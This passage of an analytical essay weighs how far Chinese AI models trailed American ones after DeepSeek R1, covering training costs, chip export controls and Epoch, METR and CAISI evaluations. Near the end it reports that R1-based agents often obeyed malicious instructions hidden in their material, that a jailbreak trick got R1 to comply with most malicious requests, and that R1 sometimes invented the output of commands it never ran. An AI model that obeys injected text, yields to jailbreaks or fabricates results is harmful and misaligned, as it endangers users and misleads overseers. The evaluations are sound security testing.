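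The people who thought China was close made mistakes too. When Wang said that China had caught up, GPT-4 was eleven months old and no Chinese model had matched it on Epoch's index. Schmidt was also wrong to say that the United States was behind, since every model at the frontier of the index has been American since 2023. Lee's September 2024 estimate of a six-to-nine-month gap fits the later average best.

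Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggests why estimates went out of date so quickly. It found that Chinese models had come close to parity on two important benchmarks, according to Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). On MMLU, the general knowledge test in the table of R1's scores, the American lead fell from 17.5 points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 in 2024, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. On MMMU, which includes questions about images, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1. The best models were scoring around 91% on MMLU by then, which left little room for a leader to pull away, so the near-parity reflects the test's limits more than the models' relative abilities. Still, anyone who formed a view in early 2024 and kept it until the following January would have overestimated the gap.

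### Who was complacent

Sacks said that "people" had thought China was years behind, but those in Washington who worked on AI and national security more often worried that China would overtake the United States. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt chaired, had suggested that China was poised to overtake it in developing new AI, according to China Leadership Monitor. Schmidt told senators at an earlier hearing that America was one or two years ahead, "not five or 10", according to the South China Morning Post's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses 'urgency' in countering China on artificial intelligence*. Toner and colleagues wrote their article because they thought people were using an inflated view of China to argue against regulating AI, and they compared that view to the missile gap. In Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI &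 China*, Ding called the overhyping of Chinese developments the number one misconception.

So the best-known statement that China was years behind came from people who believed they were correcting an overestimate. They overcorrected, at least about how soon China would match GPT-4. Ding also doubted China's ability to deploy AI, which R1's test scores don't measure. South China Morning Post's *China's adoption of AI isn't as great as Washington fears* reports that he told the Senate Intelligence Committee that analysts were overestimating this ability, since China lagged far behind America in adopting related technologies such as cloud computing.

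Complacency is easier to find among investors, whose sudden selling of Nvidia shares suggests that few had expected a cheap Chinese reasoning model. The new administration may also have been complacent. Meyer wrote on 28 January that it appeared to have been blindsided, although it had been in office only eight days.

Many people also had too much faith in the chip controls. Atalan described the conventional wisdom that American companies held a decisive advantage because they could afford enormous numbers of Nvidia chips. Schmidt admitted at Harvard that he and other experts had expected hardware restrictions to hold China back, "and it worked for a while". Even someone who knew exactly how far behind Chinese models were in 2024 could have misjudged how long the controls would keep them there.

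Lee had followed the field closely, and R1 changed his view only modestly. In March 2025 he told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything but was now probably three months behind in some areas and ahead in others (The Kathmandu Post, 2025).

### What the alarm improved

A better estimate of China's position matters only if people do something useful with it. Defenders of the alarm can point to five possible benefits, but the evidence that DeepSeek caused them is much stronger for some than for others.

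The AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American developers to release open-weight models. Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, four days before the market fell, so alarm over DeepSeek cannot be why he ordered it, though it may have influenced some of the contents. Soon after R1's release, Atalan proposed tax credits and accelerated depreciation for private investment in open-source AI, citing DeepSeek as the reason. R1 therefore prompted such proposals in Washington, but the only evidence that they influenced the plan's text is the timing.

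**Evaluation of Chinese models.** The plan also instructs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, to evaluate Chinese ones. Atalan had asked for something similar, a federal programme to test new models for bias, and cited DeepSeek's apparent slant on topics related to China as his example. The evidence for a connection is again timing and resemblance, but the connection is plausible because DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded in Apple's store, and a government has more reason to test a foreign model once its own citizens are using it. This may be the item that most improves American judgment, since officials with their own test results need not rely on a developer's release note.

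OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 5 August 2025, a little over six months after DeepSeek released R1. Only the timing links the two releases. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6 and R1 scored 139.3, which Epoch would count as equal, although gpt-oss-120b has less than a fifth as many parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model from April, scored 132.7. American programmers who wanted to run a model like R1 on their own machines now had a domestic one. But gpt-oss did not put the United States ahead in open-weight models, because less than two weeks earlier Alibaba had released an open-weight reasoning model that scored 145.3.

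**Attention to distillation.** Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and he predicted that American companies would take steps to prevent it. *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) covered the accusation the next day, and Senators Mike Rounds and Shelley Moore Capito raised the same concern that week, according to FGS Global (2025). The alarm over DeepSeek thus drew politicians' interest to distillation, but developers already knew about the problem. OpenAI replied that Chinese companies and others were "constantly trying" to distill American models and that it already took countermeasures.

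DeepSeek drew attention to chip smuggling and to loopholes in export controls. On 3 February, The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) reported a letter from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, to Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary. The senators called DeepSeek "an export control failure" and blamed corporate lobbying for loopholes in Biden's rules. Atalan separately asked for better enforcement against the black market in banned chips. Both cited DeepSeek by name, so it clearly prompted them. But loopholes and smuggling need different remedies. Nvidia had said that the chips DeepSeek described were legal, and if so, stricter enforcement would not have stopped DeepSeek from buying them.

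Participants therefore link DeepSeek directly to the new attention to distillation and chip rules, while its influence on gpt-oss and the Action Plan is inferred. Attention alone is a modest achievement, and both of the Senate's complaints could have led nowhere.

### Whether a smaller claim would have been enough

Critics of the alarm can accept all these benefits and still question whether the claim that China had reached parity was needed to get them. If Chinese models were three to six months behind, the United States would have had the same reasons to test them, release its own open models and protect its companies from distillation. Claiming parity can even weaken the case for some of these measures. Distillation and chip smuggling matter because Chinese companies may depend on better American models and chips. An official who believed that DeepSeek had caught up without them might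 reasonably conclude that there was little left to protect.

Sacks's own statements support the critics. He raised the alarm on national television while putting China three to six months behind, and "hot on our heels" was alarming enough without a claim of parity. Atalan likewise made his recommendations while denying that R1 was a Sputnik moment. Commentary such as CFR's *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* shows that a calmer account was available within days.

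The defenders answer that calm, accurate accounts had been available for a year and had changed very little. ITIF warned in August 2024 that China was closing the gap and listed eight things for policymakers to do, from stimulating private investment to speeding up the government's own use of AI. Lee's estimate of six to nine months followed in September. Neither caused anything like the reaction to R1. Within about two weeks of the market's fall, Hawley had a bill to ban imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China. Han's *Reacting to DeepSeek, US Senate bill would separate US and China efforts* described it as one of the most expansive proposals in Congress. Governments have many problems competing for their attention, the defenders argue, and a sudden fall in the stock market will always get more of it than a graph of benchmark scores. The Hill's *No, DeepSeek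 isn't America's AI Sputnik moment* rejects the comparison with 1957 but notes that Sputnik spurred the Apollo programme.

The claim that governments act only when frightened has some merit for Congress, which by Schumer's own account had made only "some progress" on AI in the previous year. But it does not hold for governments in general. The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in October 2022, the most consequential American decision about Chinese AI up to that point, without a Chinese breakthrough to alarm it.

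A shock also doesn't show policymakers how to respond. NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* reported that members of both parties were alarmed but couldn't agree on a response. Bloomberg Government reported that John Cornyn thought DeepSeek's open model was "good news" because American companies could build on it if the claims were valid. Hawley's bill, by contrast, would have cut American AI off from Chinese technology. Paul Steidler thought R1 vindicated Trump's removal of AI regulation, while Atalan saw it as a reason for the government to do more testing.

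It is also unclear whether the shock depended on the exaggerations. R1 was free to download and cheap to use, and it came from a company most Americans had never heard of. Those facts were true and surprising, and would have remained so if headlines had put R1 four months behind o1. Investors might have sold fewer Nvidia shares if they had understood how little the $6 million cost figure covered, but their reaction would then have been better informed too.

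## The view that the progress was real but its lesson was misread

People who hold a third view of R1 accept that it was a good model but deny that it showed either that export controls had failed or that American companies had wasted their money on chips. The gap between the $6 million figure and what DeepSeek really spent is central to their argument.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known case for this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published just after Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025. Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power and AI policy, and Sihao Huang made a similar argument in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss* (2025). Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published a long report in March, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and testified to a House committee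 in April.

Amodei and Allen both put DeepSeek somewhat behind the best American companies. Amodei thought V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In his testimony, Allen compared DeepSeek's January models to the best American ones of summer 2024. He described the media coverage as out of proportion to the technical achievement, but still thought R1 should be a wake-up call. He rejected the suspicion that DeepSeek had made up its results, because American university researchers had already reproduced some of them.

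### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives the length of the final training run as 2.788 million GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of chip that AI developers use, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The run used 2,048 chips, so it lasted a little under two months.

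Outsiders can check whether the number of hours is plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion out of 671 billion. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

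In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, Epoch AI calculates that the chips would have needed to run at only about 23% of their maximum speed to finish the training in the time reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from general formulas for training costs, close to DeepSeek's figure. These checks rely on DeepSeek's token count, which, as Amodei notes, nobody outside the company can verify.

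So the figure is credible as the cost of one training run. It leaves out:

- earlier research, including the trial runs that DeepSeek used to choose V3's design
- staff
- acquiring data
- the full cost of buying chips and building data centres
- running the finished model for users
- the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

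DeepSeek disclosed in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges.

The missing costs are much larger than the published one. Allen reports that the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. In 2026, Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

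It was therefore wrong to compare $5.6 million with the billions American companies spend in total, or with the hundreds of millions it may cost to develop a model from start to finish. Some estimates of American training costs also include staff. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that staff for models such as GPT-4 cost tens of millions of dollars.

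Even a comparison between two training runs can mislead if one model is much older. *Can LLMs Assist Computer Education?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 with $78 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. Part of the difference comes from the general fall in costs over those months.

A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, on a similar amount of text. Llama needed more mainly because it uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. DeepSeek's saving was real and large, but far below the ratio of thousands that people got by dividing a company's annual budget by $5.6 million.

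### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

Amodei mainly argues it was predictable that a model like V3 would be cheap to train by the end of 2024, because developers keep finding better designs and chips keep improving. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold every year.

He then compared V3 with Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He expected an equally good model to cost a quarter as much about a year later. Because he judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, he halved that figure again, so an eighth of Sonnet's cost would be normal. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

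This conclusion depends on several uncertain numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two other estimates, both close to threefold a year, that leave out the falling price of hardware. By Amodei's dates, V3 also came seven to ten months after Sonnet, not a full year. The table keeps his factor of two for quality and shows how much the American model must have cost for V3 to be on the trend. If the American model cost more than that, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts.

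| Time between the models | Costs fall fourfold a year | Costs fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $45 million | $33 million |
| 10 months | $35 million | $28 million |
| 7 months | $25 million | $21 million |

"A few" tens of millions could be above or below most of the figures in the table. V3 was therefore close to the trend, and possibly somewhat ahead of it, but Amodei's stronger claim that it was no better than the trend depends on a cost he would not disclose. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, every figure in the table should be halved, which would put V3 clearly ahead of the trend.

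GPT-4's cost gives a second check. If GPT-4 cost $78 million and costs fell fourfold a year, a model of the same quality would have cost about $7 million by the time of V3, or $11 million if costs fell threefold. V3, which RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes as a GPT-4-level model, cost $5.6 million. This again suggests that V3 was a good result, slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei and Allen both thought the real surprise was that a Chinese company had got there first.

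Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he thought had matched o1 because it appeared at an unusually favourable moment. Companies had only just begun to train models to reason, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for a huge improvement, and several companies could reach the same level at once. He expected that overlap to end as they spent more.

### The chips DeepSeek used

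DeepSeek's success could show that export controls had failed only if the controls had kept good chips away from the company, and for the most part they had not. The Biden administration's first rule, in October 2022, barred chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia could therefore keep selling a powerful chip if it slowed the connections.

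| Nvidia chip | Main difference | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Full versions | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Slower connections | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | Weaker for training, good for inference | Legal when R1 came out |

According to Allen, officials had expected Nvidia to need several years to design a chip for China. Instead, the company took finished A100s and blew electrical fuses inside them to slow their connections. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not close the loophole until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year ending that month, although this figure includes chips with other uses.

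The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer stockpiled H800s before the ban. High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any controls on them. Heim and Huang write that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. They date the real restrictions from October 2023 and conclude that it was too early to call them ineffective.

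Heim and Huang expected the real test of export controls to come when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand their data centres, since they could keep using older chips until then. They expected this particularly if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train. They also thought the controls would do more to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve than to stop any one training run. They estimated that AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their computing power to serve users. DeepSeek's later trouble with R2, its planned successor to R1, is relevant to these predictions.

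### Why efficiency can favour the side with more chips

Suppose someone finds a way to get twice as much out of every chip. A company with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 4,000, and one with 200,000 can do what used to take 400,000. The smaller company can build something it couldn't before, but the larger one still has a hundred times as much computing power. Heim and Huang call the smaller company's gain the "access effect" and the larger company's gain the "performance effect". DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies could use them on their larger stocks of chips.

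This answers the claim that R1 made a lead in chips worthless. It is less reassuring about dangerous uses of AI, because a model that can help with a serious crime remains dangerous even if someone else has a better one. Heim and Huang accept this, and say that governments must also build defences against capabilities that will spread regardless of chip policy.

Amodei argues, much as Nadella does, that American companies put what they save into training better models. Allen reports that after R1, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to spend nearly 50% more in 2025 than in 2024. These plans show that the companies still wanted chips, though not that they were right to buy them.

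*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that American laboratories already knew the main techniques DeepSeek used but had little reason to economise, because high spending on training helped them raise their valuations. Meta is the best example, since it used 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek to train a model that did worse in DeepSeek's tests. But Meta could train a much better model on the same chips by adopting DeepSeek's methods, so its past inefficiency is not a reason to own fewer chips.

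### The case that the controls backfired

Critics of the controls drew the opposite lesson. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the rules might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, and that they cost American companies sales. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar argument. DeepSeek's researchers gave it some support in a later paper, which, according to the South China Morning Post, linked their training methods to their awareness of hardware constraints.

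Allen agrees that the H800's slow connections influenced which improvements DeepSeek looked for, but he has three replies to the larger claim. First, every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. Second, the critics don't ask how far China would have got with unlimited chips. Third, Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it sold to China would have meant one fewer for customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

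The second reply is the most important but also the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe a China without controls. Barnett (2025) gives the critics better evidence. He estimated how much computing power it took to develop each of 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that even very strict limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. If so, chip controls will not stop Chinese researchers from having good ideas, though they can still limit how large a model those researchers train and how many people use it.

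Critics also say that China can get around the controls. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had acquired "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect, while Nvidia said it had used lawfully acquired H800s (CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). Allen cites eight smuggling networks that each claimed deals worth more than $100 million. Amodei responds that a country can hide $1 billion of trade in chips but not $100 billion, and that the most powerful future models will need millions of chips. Smuggling on the scale reported could still supply a company of DeepSeek's size.

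Some evidence also supports Sacks's objection that the controls encourage China to make its own chips. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a group of more than 2,000 companies aiming to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips before the 2022 controls. Allen describes an earlier order that gave government agencies three years to remove all foreign technology.

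Supporters disagree about how much the controls had achieved by January 2025. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals, which implies that the controls had not yet had much effect. Allen counted DeepSeek's outages after R1's release as evidence that the controls were working. Someone who thinks it was too early to judge the controls by DeepSeek's successes should be equally careful about its outages.

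Amodei and Allen also disagreed about how long controls could keep the United States ahead. Amodei thought well-enforced controls might give it a lasting lead, but Allen did not expect even extremely aggressive controls to secure a lead of more than a year or two, according to WorldECR (2025).

### Amodei's interest in the controls

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would benefit if Chinese companies had fewer chips. If Allen is right that Nvidia's supply was limited, Anthropic could also benefit more directly, because chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China are available to American developers and the cloud companies that serve them. Amodei had called for stronger controls a few weeks before he wrote about DeepSeek, so R1 did not lead him to this position.

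His interest matters most where readers have to take his word. Only Anthropic knows what Sonnet cost, and part of his evidence that Sonnet was better than V3 comes from the company's internal tests. His argument that V3 was no better than the trend depends on both claims. Readers can check other parts of his case themselves, such as what DeepSeek's figure excludes and the dates of the chip rules. Allen and Heim, who do not run AI companies, reached similar conclusions about the controls.

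## How far behind Chinese models were in 2025

Three organisations outside the AI companies have compared the Chinese models of 2025 with American ones: the research institute Epoch AI, the evaluator METR, and CAISI, the testing unit in the Commerce Department. Together, their results suggest the best Chinese models were usually four to nine months behind. Chinese models were almost level on some tests and much further behind on others, so people who looked at different tests could reach opposite conclusions about parity.

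### Points and months

The gap between a Chinese model and an American one can be stated as a difference in scores on the same benchmark or as a lag, meaning how much earlier an American model reached the Chinese model's level. These two measures can give very different impressions on a nearly solved benchmark such as MMLU, the general knowledge test.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same benchmarks and reported the scores in *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, R1 scored 16.7% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. GPT-5 came out 199 days after R1, but someone who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores would think the models were practically equal.

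A simple formula shows how this happens. Suppose that a model's score depends only on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty of the benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. Near the top of the scale, the same one-unit advantage separates 95% from 98%. If the leading country takes six months to gain one unit, the other country is six months behind in both cases, even though the score gap shrinks from 23 points to 3.

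Lags can mislead too, because models do not improve at a steady rate. American scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) barely rose for a year after GPT-4. When a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, the best American model was GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts only 2.6 points above GPT-4. In January 2025, R1 was 3.0 points below o1, a slightly larger gap, but its lag was about four months at most. Lags are the better guide to how long an American advantage lasts, while scores on a test that no model is close to solving are more useful for finding out what a Chinese model cannot yet do.

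### R1 on Epoch's index

Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3, about halfway between two OpenAI reasoning models. The small o1-mini, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, scored 136.4. The full o1, which developers could use from 17 December, scored 142.3. R1's lag depends on which of these one counts from:

- Americans had had a clearly better model than R1 for 34 days, since the release of o1.
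- The best American model that R1 had overtaken, o1-mini, was 130 days old.

Both counts are defensible, but a lag of 34 days implies that American ability jumped past R1's level on the day o1 came out, and a lag of 130 days ignores R1's lead of nearly three points over o1-mini. The long-run trend gives an estimate between the two. Epoch AI calculates that the best scores have risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 3.0 points between R1 and o1 represent about 77 days of progress. Adding the 34 days between the two models' releases gives a lag of 111 days, or between three and four months.

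In its own comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal. It describes the lag as the time since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese one, which seems to match the 34-day count. But the shortest lag it reports is four months, so its published figures seem to count from the release of the American model that a Chinese one has matched. Counted that way, R1 was 4.3 months behind, near the bottom of Epoch's range since 2023 and well below the average of seven months.

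The scores are estimates, and Epoch publishes an error range for each:

| Model | Country | Released | Score | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | US | 12 September 2024 | 136.4 | 131.1 to 138.0 |
| o1 | US | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 | 140.0 to 143.9 |
| R1 | China | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 | 136.9 to 141.2 |
| o3 | US | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5 to 148.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 24 September 2025 | 145.3 | 139.8 to 153.2 |

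R1's range overlaps with those of o1-mini and o1. On these figures, R1 could have equalled o1 only if R1's true score was near the top of its range and o1's was near the bottom. When Epoch AI recalculated the scores with more data in 2026, R1's range ended at 140.8 and o1's began at 140.9, which makes equality less likely still. The range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is wide enough to include the scores of o1, o3 and GPT-5.

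### How the lag changed during the year

After a Chinese company releases a model, the lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores to show the lag, counted from the matched American model, on the day of each new Chinese record and the day before.

| Date in 2025 | Best Chinese model | Latest American record it had matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
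| 20 January | R1 (139.3) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.3 months |
| 27 May | R1 | o1-mini | 8.4 months |
| 28 May | Updated R1 (141.8) | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 months |
| 24 July | Updated R1 | o1 | 7.2 months |
| 25 July | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking (145.3) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 4.0 months |
| 17 December | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.8 months |

The measured gap grew from four or five months on the day of a major Chinese release to seven or eight just before the next one. It averaged a little over six months across the whole period, close to Epoch's seven-month average since 2023. People in Washington talked most about Chinese AI just after R1 appeared, when the lag was close to its smallest, so even an accurate estimate from late January would have been too low for most of the following spring.

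Chinese scores then stopped rising. Qwen3-Max scored almost exactly the same in September as a smaller Alibaba model had in July, while the best American score rose from 147.4 for xAI's Grok 4 in July to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. By 17 December, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier. The gap between the best American and Chinese scores was 8.7 points, or seven or eight months of progress at the trend rate.

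Epoch AI's later figures show a slightly smaller gap. They put two Chinese models from late 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, within a point of o3, which counts as equal. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November, a little under seven months after o3. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed on 1 December and has the highest Chinese score of the year, at 146.5. Between the two sets of figures, Qwen3-Max lost 1.5 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 1.9. Each change is equivalent to more than a month of progress, so the data are not precise enough to state the lag to the nearest week.

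These lags are measured between public release dates. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but released it almost four months after the announcement. Counting from the announcement would make China's lag behind o3 almost four months longer. Chinese companies presumably had unreleased models too, but nobody outside the laboratories could compare the two countries' unreleased models.

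Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are not. Epoch AI notes that the gap between the countries therefore closely resembles the gap between open and closed models.

### METR's tests of longer tasks

Many benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one go. METR, a research organisation that studies how well AI models work on their own, tests models on longer tasks in programming, AI research and computer security. The model can run commands, see the results and correct its mistakes. METR reported on DeepSeek's V3 in February 2025 and on R1 in March.

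METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* tested models on 76 tasks, most of which METR keeps private so that models cannot have trained on them. METR paid human experts to attempt the tasks, which took people between five minutes and eight hours. It ran each model several times on each task and fitted a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and R1's was 35 minutes. If METR had required an 80% chance of success, no model in the comparison would have reached 20 minutes.

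R1 did slightly better than o1-preview, an early version of o1, and much worse than the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. METR concluded that R1 was at roughly the level of the best models of September 2024. This agrees with the 130-day count on Epoch's index, because OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day. METR's summary puts open-weight models seven months behind, but METR counted back from the March report, which came out about two months after R1.

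METR also gave R1 six problems in AI research, such as speeding up a program that trains models. With 16 hours for each problem, R1 did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. That was no better than V3 or GPT-4o, and about what o1 achieved in one hour. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so R1 was about eight months behind on this kind of work. The set of problems is small, but AI research is the ability that matters most to people who fear that one country could use AI to build better AI and pull away.

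R1's training in reasoning hardly helped it with long tasks. V3, which lacked that training, had a time horizon of 33 minutes in the same comparison. METR points out that, by DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat V3 by 38 percentage points on Codeforces, where the problems are clearly stated, but by only 7 on real software repairs and 3 on code editing.

The researchers saw why when they read R1's attempts. It sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run. It sometimes gave several commands, or none, when they had asked for exactly one. It also kept trying to repair failed code when it would have done better to start again.

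R1 may have been capable of more than METR measured. It had no built-in way to use tools at the time, so the researchers had to tell it to write its commands as blocks of code. They noticeably improved its results in less than a week by adjusting the software around it, and they thought further training for this kind of work could improve its performance significantly. But people who tried to use R1 for long tasks in early 2025 faced the same difficulties, so the 35-minute figure is reasonable evidence about its practical use then.

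METR's other report, *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, gives good reason to doubt that DeepSeek's high scores came from memorised answers. DeepSeek had admitted that some test questions might have leaked into its training data, and a model that had memorised the answers would do worse on questions it had not seen. METR tested V3 on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, on reworded versions of them, and on 18 questions that the test's creators had never published. V3 did about as well on the reworded questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. However, 18 questions is a small sample, and METR ran these tests on V3, not R1.

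The same METR report found V3 level with the best models of about six months earlier, and noted that open-weight models had previously been much further behind. It also calculated that R1 cost between one fifth and one twenty-eighth as much as the older American models it matched, depending on which company ran R1. In early 2025, R1 therefore competed much better on price than on ability.

### CAISI's study of DeepSeek

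The AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published its first study on 30 September. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously comprehensively compared DeepSeek with the best American models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1, which was released in August. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

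CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American models using 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gaps were largest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

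In December, CAISI published scores on eight of its benchmarks when it added Kimi K2 Thinking to the comparison:

| Benchmark (score in %) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (security) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (security) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
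| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

V3.1 was within about a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro but more than 30 points behind it on Cybench. American models also varied, and V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4, released three months earlier, on science and both mathematics tests. By November, Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score on one of the mathematics tests. Chinese models had therefore matched American ones on some mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks but remained clearly behind on work that takes many steps.

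The table can also be used to check the scores DeepSeek reported for R1 in January. On graduate-level science, CAISI's result of 72.6% was close to DeepSeek's 71.5%. On software repairs, CAISI found 25.4%, about half the 49.2% DeepSeek had reported. Results on that benchmark depend heavily on the software that passes a model's commands to the computer, so the gap does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek misreported its score. But R1's apparent parity with o1 on software repairs in January did not carry over to a different set-up.

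CAISI found that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as V3.1 across the 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. This was surprising given R1's reputation for low cost. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. For example, a job that takes three million tokens at $1 per million costs $3, while the same job done in one million tokens at $2 per million costs $2.

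In its heading for this result, NIST wrote that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the comparison included only one American model. It also tested V3.1 in the late summer of 2025, after OpenAI had released small, cheap models of its own. In January, R1 had been far cheaper than o1. DeepSeek's cost advantage had lasted only about seven months, at least against GPT-5 mini.

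Security also affects how useful a model is to businesses. CAISI gave software agents tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on the updated R1, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to obey those instructions as agents built on the leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Customers did not seem to be put off. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, though it also lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged.

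### Objections to CAISI's study

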